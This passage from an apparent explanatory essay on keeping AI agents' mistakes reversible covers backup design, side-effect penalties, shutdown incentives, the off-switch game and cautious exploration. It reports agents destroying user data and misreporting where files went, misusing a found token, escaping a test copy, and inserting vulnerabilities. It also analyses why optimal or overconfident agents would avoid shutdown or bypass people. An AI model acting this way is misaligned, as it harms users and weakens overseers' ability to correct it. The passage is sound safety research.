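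Vanlightly also describes a smaller case with Google's Gemini CLI, an agent that works on the command line. It tried to create a folder and didn't notice that the command had failed. It then moved the user's files into the missing folder one at a time, which destroyed them. When the user asked it to reverse the move, it looked for the files in a folder that had never existed. After a mistake, an agent can therefore be wrong when it says data is lost and when it says data is safe, so a person should check the actual data and backups before accepting either claim.

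PocketOS lost its live database and its backups to a single command because both were on the same volume. If an agent can delete the backup as well as the original, a mistake or a planted instruction can remove both.

Backups should be kept in a separate account whose passwords and access tokens the agent never holds. The agent may be allowed to request new backups but not to delete or overwrite old ones. With soft deletion, a separate program should likewise remove the hidden records once the retention period ends.

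The company also has to keep backups for longer than it may take to notice a mistake. If it keeps daily backups for 30 days and discovers 40 days after the deletion that it needed the customer records, every remaining backup was made after they were deleted. Also keeping one backup a month for a little over a year would cover mistakes found in the annual audit, with only about 13 more copies.

Finally, someone should practise restoring the data before an emergency. The safest way is to restore the backup into a separate database, check that the expected records are there, and then copy over only the records missing from the live system. This takes longer than replacing the whole database, but it keeps the orders that customers have placed since the backup.

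## Training a system to leave people's options open

The safeguards described so far work from outside the agent, through its tools or someone who checks its actions. A designer can also change the objective so that the agent loses reward for irreversible changes it could have avoided. A general penalty for closing off options might cover harms the designer forgot to list, such as the loss of records the company still needs.

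Researchers have mostly tested this idea in gridworlds, simple simulations in which an agent moves from square to square and pushes things around.

### Relative reachability

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare two agents. One has to cross a room quickly and shouldn't break a vase on the way. The other has to make an omelette, so it must break eggs. A ban on all irreversible actions would rule out the omelette, so they subtract a penalty from the reward instead:

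total reward = *r* − β · *d*(*s*; *s*′)

Here *r* is the reward for the task, *s* is the state after the action, *s*′ is a baseline state for comparison, such as the state if the agent had done nothing, and β is the weight of the penalty. The measure *d* is **relative reachability**:

*d*(*s*; *s*′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(*R*(*s*′; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0)

The sum runs over all |S| possible states *x* and counts only losses in *R*(*s*; *x*), which is how easily the agent can get from *s* to *x*, from 0 (impossible) to 1.

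In one gridworld, a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest route pushes the box down into a corner, where it stays forever. A slightly longer route pushes it to the right, and the agent can later push it back. Suppose that, out of 100 states, pushing the box down makes 60 unreachable and pushing it right makes 5 unreachable. If the penalty is β times the fraction of states made unreachable, the penalties are 0.60β and 0.05β. If the longer route takes two extra steps and the agent loses one point for each, it chooses that route when 0.55β is more than 2, so β must be above about 3.6.

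A simpler measure depends only on whether the agent can return to the baseline state. It fails here because an agent that pushes the box right and then back ends up on the other side of the box. Neither push can be exactly undone, so both get the maximum penalty. This measure also gives the same penalty for breaking a hundred vases as for breaking one.

In Krakovna and colleagues' experiment, agents trained with relative reachability took the safe route, while agents trained with the simpler measure or no penalty pushed the box into the corner. But the team tried eight values of β for each penalty and kept the one that scored best on the designer's true preferences, which the agent couldn't see. Designers need a general penalty only when they can't write those preferences down, so they couldn't choose β this way.

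### Attainable utility preservation

An agent can also do harm without making any state unreachable, for instance by making other work slower or more expensive. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, therefore measure how an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals. Their method is **attainable utility preservation**, or AUP. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, and the agent receives

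*R*(*s*, *a*) − λ · Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)| / Σ *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)

where *R* is the reward for the task, λ is the weight of the penalty and ∅ means doing nothing. *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the total reward the agent could collect under auxiliary function *i* if it took action *a* and then did its best.

Suppose the agent could collect 10, 8 and 6 under three auxiliary functions if it did nothing now. If pushing the box into the corner lowers these to 4, 8 and 3, the changes add up to 9, which is 0.375 of the original total of 24. With λ at 0.67, the penalty for the push is about 0.25. Pushing the box right might lower only the first figure, from 10 to 9, for a penalty of about 0.03.

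The auxiliary functions can be random. An action that interferes with many unrelated goals probably also interferes with the one the designer should have specified. Turner and colleagues normally used 30 random functions, but found that five were enough to prevent side effects.

They tested several versions in five gridworlds:

| Version | Keeps a crate out of the corner | Avoids bumping into a person | Leaves the off switch alone | Doesn't put a rescued vase back in danger | Lets a pallet reach a person |
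|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Full AUP | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| AUP, counting only losses | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| AUP, compared with the starting state | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| AUP, compared with never having acted | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Relative reachability | yes | yes | no | no | yes |

The full version used a perfect simulator of each gridworld to look ahead. A version without a simulator failed the off-switch test. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would pass all five tests if it used AUP's baseline and also counted gains.

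### Choosing what to compare with

The last two AUP rows in the table show how much depends on the baseline. If the penalty compares the world with its starting state, the agent has a reason to stop changes that people are making. In Krakovna and colleagues' sushi restaurant, a dish moves along a belt towards a hungry customer. With this baseline, the agent took the dish off the belt because eating the sushi is irreversible, even though it could have reached its goal just as quickly without touching the dish. A database agent trained this way might prevent customers from closing their accounts.

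Comparing with a world in which the agent never acted removes this problem but creates another. In a second gridworld, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt that would otherwise carry it to destruction. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the agent is penalized for as long as the vase is intact. The agent therefore collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt, a behavior called **offsetting**.

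The usual remedy is to compare each action with doing nothing for just that step. The agent is then penalized only once for each change, when it makes it, and gains nothing by reversing a good one. Comparing only the next moment would miss delayed damage, such as when the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt that breaks it two steps later. The method therefore simulates what would happen if the agent did nothing further after either choice, which requires a good model of the world.

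Doing nothing can also be a bad baseline. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing leads to a crash. Under that baseline, spilling coffee in the car carries no penalty, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. "Keep following the road" would be a better baseline, but they admit such a default is hard to define for every task.

### When the penalty discourages useful change

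AUP aims to keep options open, but it also penalizes the agent for becoming more capable, to discourage it from disabling its off switch. If doing nothing would lead to shutdown, disabling the switch greatly increases what the agent can achieve. A penalty that counts only losses doesn't cover this increase, and in the tests, agents with such a penalty disabled the switch.

But many useful actions also increase what an agent can do. An agent that builds a backup system makes more mistakes repairable, and AUP may penalise it for that. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that penalising gains can hinder desirable change.

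One reply is to adjust the weight, λ. In Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, reaching the goal ends the episode, so the agent can no longer collect any auxiliary reward. It therefore receives 1 − λ for finishing, and never finishes if λ is above 1. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does useful work. This is sensible in a simulator, but a weight that is safe there may be too low for a live database.

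Another response is to choose auxiliary goals that matter for the job. If a factory robot first learns to handle vases, clean floors and operate machinery, the penalty it later receives can reflect damage to any of these. Krakovna and colleagues similarly suggest giving more weight to states that people value.

### Learning from the order of events

Relative reachability compares all pairs of states, so it works only in tiny worlds. A database of 40,000 records, each either present or deleted, has 2 to the power of 40,000 possible states. AUP doesn't need a list of states, but the agent still has to learn how well it could pursue each auxiliary goal.

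Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, estimate reversibility from experience instead. They show a neural network two observations from the same run in random order and train it to predict which came first. Ferret (2021), in *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, explains the idea with a glass and a rubber ball. The glass is always on the table before it lies broken on the floor, so the order is easy to predict. The ball bounces back up, so either position may come first. If the network is very confident about the order, the method treats the change as irreversible.

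Suppose an agent following its current policy has probability φ of returning to a state after taking a certain action. The estimate from the order of events is at least φ/2, so if the estimate is 0.1, the agent has at most a 20% chance of returning.

The designer can use this estimate in two ways. *Reversibility-aware exploration* penalizes actions that seem irreversible but still allows them. *Reversibility-aware control* rejects such actions and makes the agent choose again.

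Grinsztajn and colleagues tested the penalty on 1,000 levels of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them. About 1% of actions are irreversible, but about half of the levels can't be solved without at least one irreversible action. An agent trained with the penalty got stuck less often than the same agent trained without it. It also solved nearly all the levels, so the penalty didn't stop it from making the irreversible moves it needed.

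One test of the filter was balancing a pole on a moving cart. With the filter rejecting risky actions, an agent that chose at random kept the pole up for all 50,000 steps. Two standard learning agents scored at most 1,152 and 2,801. In another test, the filter let an agent learn to reach a goal without stepping on grass, which it would have spoiled. However, the filter had learned from recorded runs of an agent that moved at random and presumably spoiled plenty of grass. That experience has to come from a simulator or from past accidents.

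The method can also mistake a habit for a physical limit. If nobody has ever needed to restore an archived record, archiving will look as final as deletion. Grinsztajn and colleagues reduce this risk by learning from agents whose behaviour varies. *Learning to Undo* (2025) criticises the method for comparing only events that are close together, which can miss a slow route back to an earlier state, and for applying one threshold to every situation. It proposes keeping an updated estimate of how often the agent actually gets back, and rolling back harmful steps. A learned estimate can also help decide when to involve a person, as in *When to Ask for Help* (2022), where a classifier checks whether the agent has reached a state it can't reverse.

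### Whose options stay open

All these methods measure what the *agent* can still do. Suppose an agent changes the database administrator's password and keeps a copy of the new one. It can still do everything it could before, and can change the password back at any time, so the penalty is small. But the administrator can no longer log in. If the agent instead gave up its own access and left the administrator in sole control, AUP would penalize it heavily.

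Turner and colleagues want to preserve the agent's abilities so that it can still pursue the right objective after its designers correct the reward. This helps only if the designers can still make the correction and the agent then follows it.

A designer could measure people's options directly. Earlier studies did this with empowerment, which is how much a person's actions influence what happens next. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) cites work in which agents that increased a person's empowerment behaved helpfully, while agents that reduced it behaved adversarially. But empowerment doesn't account for what the person wants to control. An agent could replace an option the person values with one they don't care about, and their empowerment might stay the same.

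### Why the best policy often avoids shutdown

Turner and colleagues ask how often the best policy keeps the agent's own options open. They define power as the average amount an agent could achieve across many possible goals:

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

*V*\* is the largest total reward the agent could get from state *s* under reward function *R*, and E is the average over reward functions. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, is higher for an agent that gives more weight to later rewards. The formula leaves out the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer influence.

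Suppose a robot stands at a fork. One way leads to shutdown, which it can't leave. The other leads to a hallway with three rooms, and it can stay in any of them. Shutdown and the three rooms have the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order. If the robot maximises its long-run average reward, shutdown is best in 6 of the 24 possible orders and one of the rooms is best in the other 18. Averaged over all 24 orders, the reward is 2.5 for shutdown and 3.75 for the best room.

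The proof works by swapping rewards. Whenever shutdown has the highest reward, swapping its reward with the first room's makes the first room best. Every reward function that favours shutdown can therefore be paired with one that favours staying on. In general, the theorem requires that the larger set of options contains a copy of the smaller one, and that the two sets are separate. "Most reward functions" means that, for any given collection of reward values, at least as many ways of assigning them to the states favour the larger set as favour the smaller one.

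Shutdown is a single final state, and a system that stays on can usually reach many others, so this result doesn't require a desire to survive. Turner and colleagues apply the theorem to Pac-Man. When a ghost is about to catch the player, moving toward it leads to one "game over" state, while other directions lead to thousands of possible outcomes. For most reward functions, the player should avoid the ghost, even if the rewards are unrelated to the game's usual score.

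The theorem is limited evidence about trained systems because it covers only exactly optimal policies, in worlds with a finite number of states that the agent can observe fully. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that real systems are rarely optimal and see only part of their surroundings, though they expect the main conclusions to carry over. They also give an example in which gaining power is a detour for most reward functions, and they conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents would accumulate resources.

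The theorem also gives every rearrangement of the rewards equal weight, but designers don't choose rewards at random. In the example, a designer could choose one of the six orders that favour shutdown. The incentive depends on the agent's time horizon too, because if only the next reward counts, shutdown and the hallway are equally likely to be better. The theorem therefore shows that designers can easily create an incentive to avoid shutdown by accident, but it doesn't show how often training produces a system that acts on that incentive.

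AUP works against this incentive because it also penalises gains in ability. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) includes AUP for a related purpose, so that correcting the reward later is still useful.

### The off-switch game

An agent may also have a reason to accept shutdown if it is uncertain what people want. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this with a robot that is trying to do what is best for a person. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

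Suppose the action has a 0.6 chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 0.4 chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the person never makes a mistake, they will allow the action only when it is good, so deferring to them is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The robot therefore gains 4 by leaving its off switch alone, compared with acting at once. As with option value in economics, the gain comes from choosing after more information has arrived.

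People do make mistakes. If the person decides wrongly at rate *e*, deferring is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e* = 6 − 10*e*

If the person is wrong 10% of the time, deferring to them is still worth 5. At a 40% error rate, deferring is worth 2, the same as acting at once, and above that the robot does better by ignoring the person.

When gains and losses are equal, this threshold is the robot's own chance of being wrong. A robot that expects the action to be good should then defer only if the person is less likely to be wrong than it is, as in Chow's rule with no penalty for review. If the robot is 99% sure, it has a reason to bypass anyone who errs more than 1% of the time. The incentive to defer weakens as the robot becomes more confident, whether or not its confidence is justified.

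A system can be right to bypass the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. In their model, people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls the original assumptions about beliefs and human error unrealistic in most cases, and works out the robot's best choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies the game when the players don't have full information.

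The more serious objection is that the robot's model of the person may be wrong. Suppose an administrator errs 5% of the time, so deferring is really worth 5.5. If the robot's model puts her error rate at 45%, it calculates a value of 1.5 and acts without her. Or suppose she wants to keep the old records for legal reasons, but every set of preferences in the robot's model makes deletion worth +10. The robot then interprets her refusal as a mistake, however often she repeats it. In their AUP paper, Turner and colleagues cite Ryan Carey (2018), who showed that this approach depends on a correct description of what people might want. They argue that AUP doesn't need one, because shutdown changes the agent's ability to pursue almost any goal. But AUP depends on its baseline and auxiliary goals.

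### What is known for language-model agents

There seem to be no published results from 2025 or 2026 for a language-model agent trained with relative reachability or AUP. The closest work applies a similar penalty when the agent chooses an action, without changing how the model is trained. Overman and Bayati (2026) point out in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* that AUP requires the best attainable result for every auxiliary goal, provides no principled way to choose λ, and offers no guarantee about how often harm occurs.

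They replace the auxiliary goals with scores from several overseers, which can be smaller language models. The system chooses the action with the highest value of

*U*(*s*, *a*) − λ · Σ |*q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*₀)|

where *U* is the agent's own score for the action, *q*ᵢ is overseer *i*'s score and *a*₀ is a cautious default. The weight λ rises after a harmful action and falls after a harmless one. With a target rate of 10% and the step size in their game tests, one avoidable violation raises λ by 0.09 and each clean step lowers it by 0.01, so nine clean steps cancel one violation.

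Overman and Bayati tested this on text adventures from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that labels unethical choices such as stealing and deception. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as overseers. These are the averages for ten runs of one game:

| Setting | Rate of avoidable violations | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
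| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the most cautious action | 0% | 35.0 |

A moderate penalty removed about two fifths of the violations without visibly reducing the reward, while the strictest target reduced the reward by about a quarter. The rewards varied considerably between runs, and the violation counts came from further calls to the model that was playing. In a separate test, weaker models also limited how often a coding agent succeeded in deliberately inserting vulnerabilities.

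The method suits frequent, minor harms better than rare, irreversible ones. It needs feedback soon after each action on whether the action did harm, but a lost customer record may go unnoticed until an audit. It also controls only a long-run average, and Overman and Bayati recommend separate monitoring for rare catastrophes.

An agent that can return its environment to an earlier state, as with AgentRewind, has less need to predict which actions are irreversible. *Travel Back To Move Forward* (2026) applies this approach to a language-model agent playing Sokoban.

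To try such a penalty on a database agent, a designer could have the overseers score what people will still be able to do after each action. They could check whether the administrator could restore the records, whether the auditor could still run last year's report, and whether someone could still revoke the agent's access. The password change would score badly on the first and third checks, even though the agent lost none of its own options.

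## Limiting what a deployed system may try

Undo methods and penalties for closing off options work best when somebody already knows roughly what an action will do. A deployed agent also faces actions whose effects are unknown, and sometimes the only way to learn the effects is to try the action. The designer then has to decide what the agent may try and how much it may lose.

### The Heaven or Hell problem

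Suppose an agent that looks after a database finds two undocumented maintenance commands. One would permanently make the database ten times faster, and the other would erase the database and its backups. The agent can't tell from the names which is which, and it can't read their code.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the **Heaven or Hell problem**. In its version, one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. If Heaven gives a reward of 1 per step and Hell gives 0, an agent that guesses gets on average 500,000 less reward over a million steps than one that chooses correctly. A better learning method doesn't help, because the agent gets its first evidence only after it has chosen. An agent that isn't allowed to run either command avoids Hell but can't reach Heaven.

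Any useful guarantee therefore needs an extra assumption, and most of learning theory assumes that the agent can recover from every error. Some researchers return the agent to its starting point after each attempt. Others assume that it can get from any state to any other. In **bandit problems**, where a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs, it is enough to assume that a single choice can lose only a limited amount. If the worst trial loses 100 units of payoff and the method it reveals gains an extra 1 unit a day, the gains make up for that loss after 100 days.

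The way researchers measure success can also hide the assumption. Some compare the agent's performance with the best possible performance from its present position. By that standard, an agent in Hell performs perfectly, because nothing it does there makes a difference.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies agents that are certain to approach the best performance still open to them in any environment a computer could simulate. Such an agent can never entirely stop testing options that look bad, because one of them might be better than everything it knows. The paper proves that, with probability 1, every possible event then either happens or becomes permanently unreachable for the agent. The agent therefore eventually gets destroyed or becomes so restricted that it couldn't destroy itself if it tried. As a rough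 illustration, an agent that repeatedly takes a 1% risk of destruction has a 99.3% chance of being destroyed within 500 trials.

The theorem assumes that the environment offers no way to collect nearly the maximum reward forever, since an agent that found one could stop exploring. It also applies to agents that rule out no computable environment in advance. Deployed agents start with a lot of knowledge and don't explore forever, so the theorem doesn't predict that they will destroy themselves. But it does show that a designer shouldn't ask for a guarantee that an agent will eventually find the best policy in every environment.

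### Learning when to abstain

An agent that can always do nothing without penalty can avoid the Heaven or Hell problem, but it still has to learn when to act. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) studies this with a simple model. In each round, the agent sees an input and either follows a policy it already has (*commits*) or abstains and earns 0. Committing can earn at most 1 but can lose any amount.

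The policy works on familiar inputs, which the model places at the origin. An input's distance from the origin measures how unfamiliar it is, and the reward for committing can change by at most *L* per unit of distance.

Their first impossibility result shows why the agent needs caution. Suppose the reward for committing is 1 minus the distance, so committing on an input 8 units away gives a reward of -7. Suppose the distance is 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on. Each of these infinitely many possibilities adds 1 to the average distance, so the average is infinite. An algorithm that always commits in the first round then has an infinite expected loss. Standard bandit algorithms have this flaw because they begin by trying every option at least once.

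Caution can't help if every input is very unfamiliar. In the second result, all inputs lie at distance *T*, where *T* is the number of rounds. The policy might earn 1 every time or lose *LT* − 1 every time, and the agent can't tell which without committing. With 1,000 rounds, *L* = 1 and even odds, an agent that commits even once falls short of the best possible total by at least 499.5 on average, and one that never commits falls short by 500. The shortfall grows in proportion to the number of rounds whatever the agent does, and Liaw and Plaut conclude that it should abstain throughout.

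Between these extremes, their algorithm works as follows:

1. It draws a ball of radius ln *T* around the origin, called the **trusted region**, and abstains on everything outside it.
2. It divides the region into small cubes with sides of length *T* to the power −1/(*n* + 2), where *n* is the number of dimensions needed to describe an input.
3. When an input falls into a cube, the agent commits and records the reward, unless earlier results have already ruled that cube out.
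4. It rules a cube out when the average reward there is below zero even after adding a margin for chance and for differences within the cube.

For a million rounds in one dimension, the region extends 13.8 units to each side and contains about 2,760 intervals, each 0.01 wide.

"Trusted" is a slightly misleading name, because the agent does try harmful actions inside the region. It gives the policy the benefit of the doubt there, and the region's edge limits the loss from any one mistake. If *L* is 1, that limit is roughly 14 in the example. A designer using this method would have to check that the company could bear the worst loss at the edge, since the agent may incur it many times in different cubes.

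Liaw and Plaut prove that the total loss grows more slowly than time for any fixed distribution of inputs, but the guarantee is weak over realistic periods. Over a million rounds in one dimension, the main part of their bound is about 1.9 million, ignoring constants, while an agent that always abstained could lose at most a million. The bound falls below the most such an agent could lose only after about 25 million rounds.

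In simulations of up to 500,000 rounds, the algorithm did better than the bound suggests. The hardest test combined a policy that works only near the origin with inputs from a Cauchy distribution, which often produces extreme values. A standard algorithm explored recklessly and lost heavily, while the cautious one learned where to commit. When the inputs came from a normal distribution, the standard algorithm also did well, because extreme inputs almost never occurred.

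Caution loses rewards when the policy works everywhere. About 5% of the Cauchy inputs fall outside the trusted region, so over 500,000 rounds the cautious agent would miss about 24,000 in rewards that it could have collected safely. It would never discover this, because it never commits outside that region. The algorithm also assumes that inputs arrive independently from one unchanging distribution, and the designer has to supply *L* and the amount of noise in the rewards.

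### Learning with a mentor

A **mentor** is a supervisor whom the learner can ask what to do in its present state. The mentor can reveal that a command is ruinous without anyone having to run it. Cohen and colleagues' agent, Mentee, leaves exploration to its mentor and is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn more from doing so. In the limit, Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor and almost never defers. But this guarantee applies to Mentee's performance from whatever state it has reached, so it doesn't cover damage done on the way there.

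Plaut and colleagues use a stricter measure. They run the mentor and the agent separately from the same starting point and define regret as the difference in their expected total rewards. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, the agent's regret grows with every further step.

Their agent starts with no knowledge of its environment and learns to imitate the mentor. (Methods for training a hand-over rule from past data are a different approach to a similar problem.) At each step it does the following:

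1. A learning program that has seen some of the mentor's earlier choices proposes an action.
2. The agent looks through the unfamiliar states in which it has asked before, and checks whether the mentor chose this same action in one close to the present state.
3. If not, it asks the mentor, takes the action the mentor would take, and stores the state and the answer.
4. If so, it takes the proposed action. In a random share of these familiar states it also asks the mentor, so that the learning program keeps improving.

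The second step checks both the state and the action. Suppose the mentor has often told the agent to archive records like these but has never told it to delete them. If the learning program proposes deletion, the agent asks the mentor, even though the records are familiar.

The method works only if advice carries over from one state to a similar one, an assumption Plaut and colleagues call **local generalization**. Under this assumption, using the mentor's advice from a state at distance *d* can raise the chance of a catastrophe by at most *L* × *d*. If *L* is 0.01 and the states are 0.1 apart, the extra risk is at most 0.1%.

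A low risk per step isn't enough, because an agent that takes a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster at every step is almost certain to meet one within a million steps. Plaut and colleagues therefore first prove a bound on how much the agent's total chance of catastrophe exceeds the mentor's. An agent set up for a longer period uses a stricter standard of familiarity, and the bound falls towards zero as the period gets longer. They then use this bound to derive their main result, that both the agent's regret and the number of questions it asks grow more slowly than time, so the average regret per step and the rate of questions both approach zero.

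Earlier work had proved similar guarantees only for environments with a finite number of states, where an agent with enough time can ask about each one. Those guarantees are little help for a database agent, which will probably never see exactly the same situation twice.

The result rests on these assumptions:

- The mentor answers every question before the agent has to act, and always follows the same policy.
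- The mentor's policy belongs to a known set of policies that is simple enough to learn.
- Local generalization holds.
- The agent sees the whole state and can measure exactly how far it is from earlier ones.

The mentor doesn't have to be perfect. But the theorem only guarantees performance close to the mentor's, so the agent may copy the mentor's bad habits. The agent also doesn't need to see any rewards, which suits a database agent whose mistakes may stay hidden until an audit.

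### The price of many dimensions

The main term in both the regret and the number of questions is *T* to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2). The figures below ignore constants and, for regret, a factor that grows with the logarithm of *T*:

| Dimensions (*n*) | Exponent | Main term over a million steps | Familiar states in which the agent asks anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 32,000 | 3.2% |
| 2 | 5/6 | 100,000 | 10% |
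| 10 | 21/22 | 534,000 | 53% |
| 1,000 | 2001/2002 | 993,000 | 99% |

With one dimension, the agent eventually needs little help, but with ten it asks about more than half of the states it already considers familiar. Including the logarithm (about 14 here), the regret bound for ten dimensions is several million. The agent can lose at most a million over this period, so the bound provides no useful guarantee.

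The cause is the number of examples needed to cover a space. About ten examples spaced 0.1 apart cover a line of length 1, but a grid with the same spacing in ten dimensions needs ten billion. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use, partly for this reason and partly because it takes too much computation. They expect that giving the agent examples at the start could improve the bounds considerably.

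### Practical methods and what they must know

Other methods replace the mentor with knowledge that the designer supplies beforehand.

| Method | What the agent may do | What the designer must know |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained Markov decision process | Earn as much reward as it can while the expected total of a separate cost stays below a limit | The constraint itself, or a safe policy and how far it stays below the limit |
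| Shield | Take any action after which the system can still stay safe | Which states are dangerous and which actions lead to them |
| Growing safe set | Try settings close to those that have already proved safe | A safe starting point and how quickly harm can increase |
| Conservative bandit | Try something new when past earnings cover the worst result | The worst result, and the usual earnings or a way to estimate them |

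A **Markov decision process** is the loop of states, actions and rewards from reinforcement learning. The constrained version adds a cost *c* and a limit *d*, and looks for the policy that gives

the highest E[Σ *r*] while keeping E[Σ *c*] ≤ *d*.

Suppose a company accepts an average of five failed orders a day. Its existing policy causes three, and a day's trial of a new policy could cause at most 100. The agent can run a trial on a random 2% of days, because the expected failures are then at most 0.98 × 3 + 0.02 × 100 = 4.94 a day. Liaw and Plaut point out that methods with a safe fallback generally need both a limit on the harm one step can do and a known gap between the safe policy and the constraint. If a trial could cause 10,000 failed orders, the agent could run one on only 0.02% of days, and without any limit on the harm it could run none.

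A limit on expected harm also permits rare disasters. A policy with a 1 in 10,000 chance of erasing all 40,000 customer records loses four records on average, so it satisfies a limit of five expected losses. If even one such erasure would be unacceptable, the designer should forbid the action outright rather than rely on a limit on the average.

A **shield** is a program that blocks an unsafe action and may substitute a safe one. It resembles the fixed rules of an approval gate, but it also predicts the effects of actions. Suppose a backup job writes 2 GB a minute and takes five minutes to stop. The shield has to stop the job while at least 10 GB are free, or the disk will fill before the job ends. This works because the shield can predict how disk space will change. A shield for the old customer records would need information about which programs read them, which the agent doesn't have.

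A **growing safe set** starts from a setting known to be safe and expands outward. Suppose a database handles 100 requests a second with a response time of 200 milliseconds, and the company allows up to 500 milliseconds. If each extra request per second adds at most 2 milliseconds, the agent can safely go up to 250 requests a second. It tries 250 and measures 350 milliseconds, which leaves a margin of 150 milliseconds, so it can go up to 325. The steps get shorter as the response time approaches the limit.

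The method fails if harm arrives suddenly. If the database crashes at 300 requests a second, the readings at 250 may give no warning. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm currently keeps its trusted region fixed, but they suggest a similar extension in which good results in one cube would justify expanding the region around it.

### Earning the right to experiment

*Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) addresses a common business problem, in which a company wants to try new versions of its website but can't afford to let revenue fall more than 10% below its usual level at any time. A/B testing on a tenth of the traffic would respect that limit, but finding the best version may take too long when the differences are small.

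Their rule is that after every day *t*,

total earnings ≥ (1 − α) × (usual daily earnings) × *t*

where α is the share the company is willing to lose. Suppose a business normally earns 100 a day and accepts a 5% loss. A trial might earn nothing. If the business uses its normal method for the first *t* − 1 days and runs the trial on day *t*, it needs 100(*t* − 1) ≥ 95*t*, so the first trial is allowed on day 20. By then it has earned 19 × 100 = 1,900, which is exactly 95% of 2,000.

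If the trial earns nothing, the business has used up its whole allowance and has to wait until day 40 for another. If it earns 90, the next trial can be on day 22. A single good day may be luck, so Wu and colleagues' algorithm is more cautious and counts only the lowest average earnings for each new method that fit the results so far.

Wu and colleagues show that switching between saving up an allowance and experimenting only adds to the worst-case regret, while the simpler approach of saving up a large allowance first and experimenting freely afterwards multiplies it. Some added regret is unavoidable. In their simulations with α at 10%, the algorithm eventually did nearly as well as one with no constraint.

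*Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) extends the method to choices that depend on the situation, such as which offer to show a particular customer. It assumes that the expected reward is a weighted sum of known features. It compares the agent's reward with what the company's existing strategy would have earned in the same situations.

In the website example, a trial can't earn less than zero, but other actions can do lasting damage. If a trial could cost 40,000, as deleting needed customer records would in the earlier database calculation, the same arithmetic shows that the business would have to wait until day 8,020, almost 22 years. Even then, having saved enough money wouldn't make the deletion wise, since the allowance measures only what the company can afford to lose.

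The allowance also builds up, so an agent that follows the usual method for a year saves 1,825 and could then lose all of it in a single day. A designer can prevent this by capping the savings, for instance at 200.

### Limits for language-model agents

Most language-model agents have no explicit rule for exploration. They try things when they get stuck, so a designer has to limit what those attempts can do.

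An agent should try **read-only probes** first. The theory of abstaining learners assumes that an agent learns nothing when it doesn't act, but a database agent can search the code, read the logs and count the affected records without changing anything. Its position is therefore better than the impossibility results suggest. The designer still has to restrict where the agent can send requests, because even a read-only request can leak data.

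An agent can recover from errors it makes in a **simulated copy**. For example, it can restore a backup into a separate database, delete the old records there, and run the accounting program against it. If the program fails, the agent learns that deleting the records causes a problem, and the original data is still intact. AgentRewind similarly lets an agent try a repair and return to an earlier state if the repair fails.

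A copy of the live system can mislead if it leaves out something that matters, such as a partner company's program that connects once a quarter. The designer must also keep live passwords and network connections out of the copy. Otherwise, an agent running in it may email real customers or leave the copy, as agents under test did in July 2026.

**Small trials** are useful when a copy can't answer the question. A trial should have small consequences, and limiting the number of cases doesn't guarantee that. Hiding 300 records that someone can restore is safer than permanently deleting three. If hiding 300 randomly chosen records causes no complaints, up to 1% of all records could still be needed (at 95% confidence), which is 400 of the 40,000. The agent should therefore hide the next batch too, rather than delete everything. It should also choose records of different ages and types, and wait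 long enough for problems to appear.

**Spending limits** should count the most an action could cost, and a program outside the model should reserve that amount before the action runs. If an agent with a 100-dollar limit starts a cloud job that could cost 80 dollars, it shouldn't be able to start another 80-dollar job while the first is running. Agents also need a shared limit, because if 300 agents can each spend 50 dollars on experiments, one misleading instruction that reaches all of them could cost 15,000 dollars.

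**Scope limits** restrict which tables, accounts and services the agent can reach. They cover harm that isn't measured in money, such as a leaked customer list. The limits should be built into the access token, because written instructions didn't stop the PocketOS agent from misusing a powerful token it had found.

### Evidence on agents that can quit

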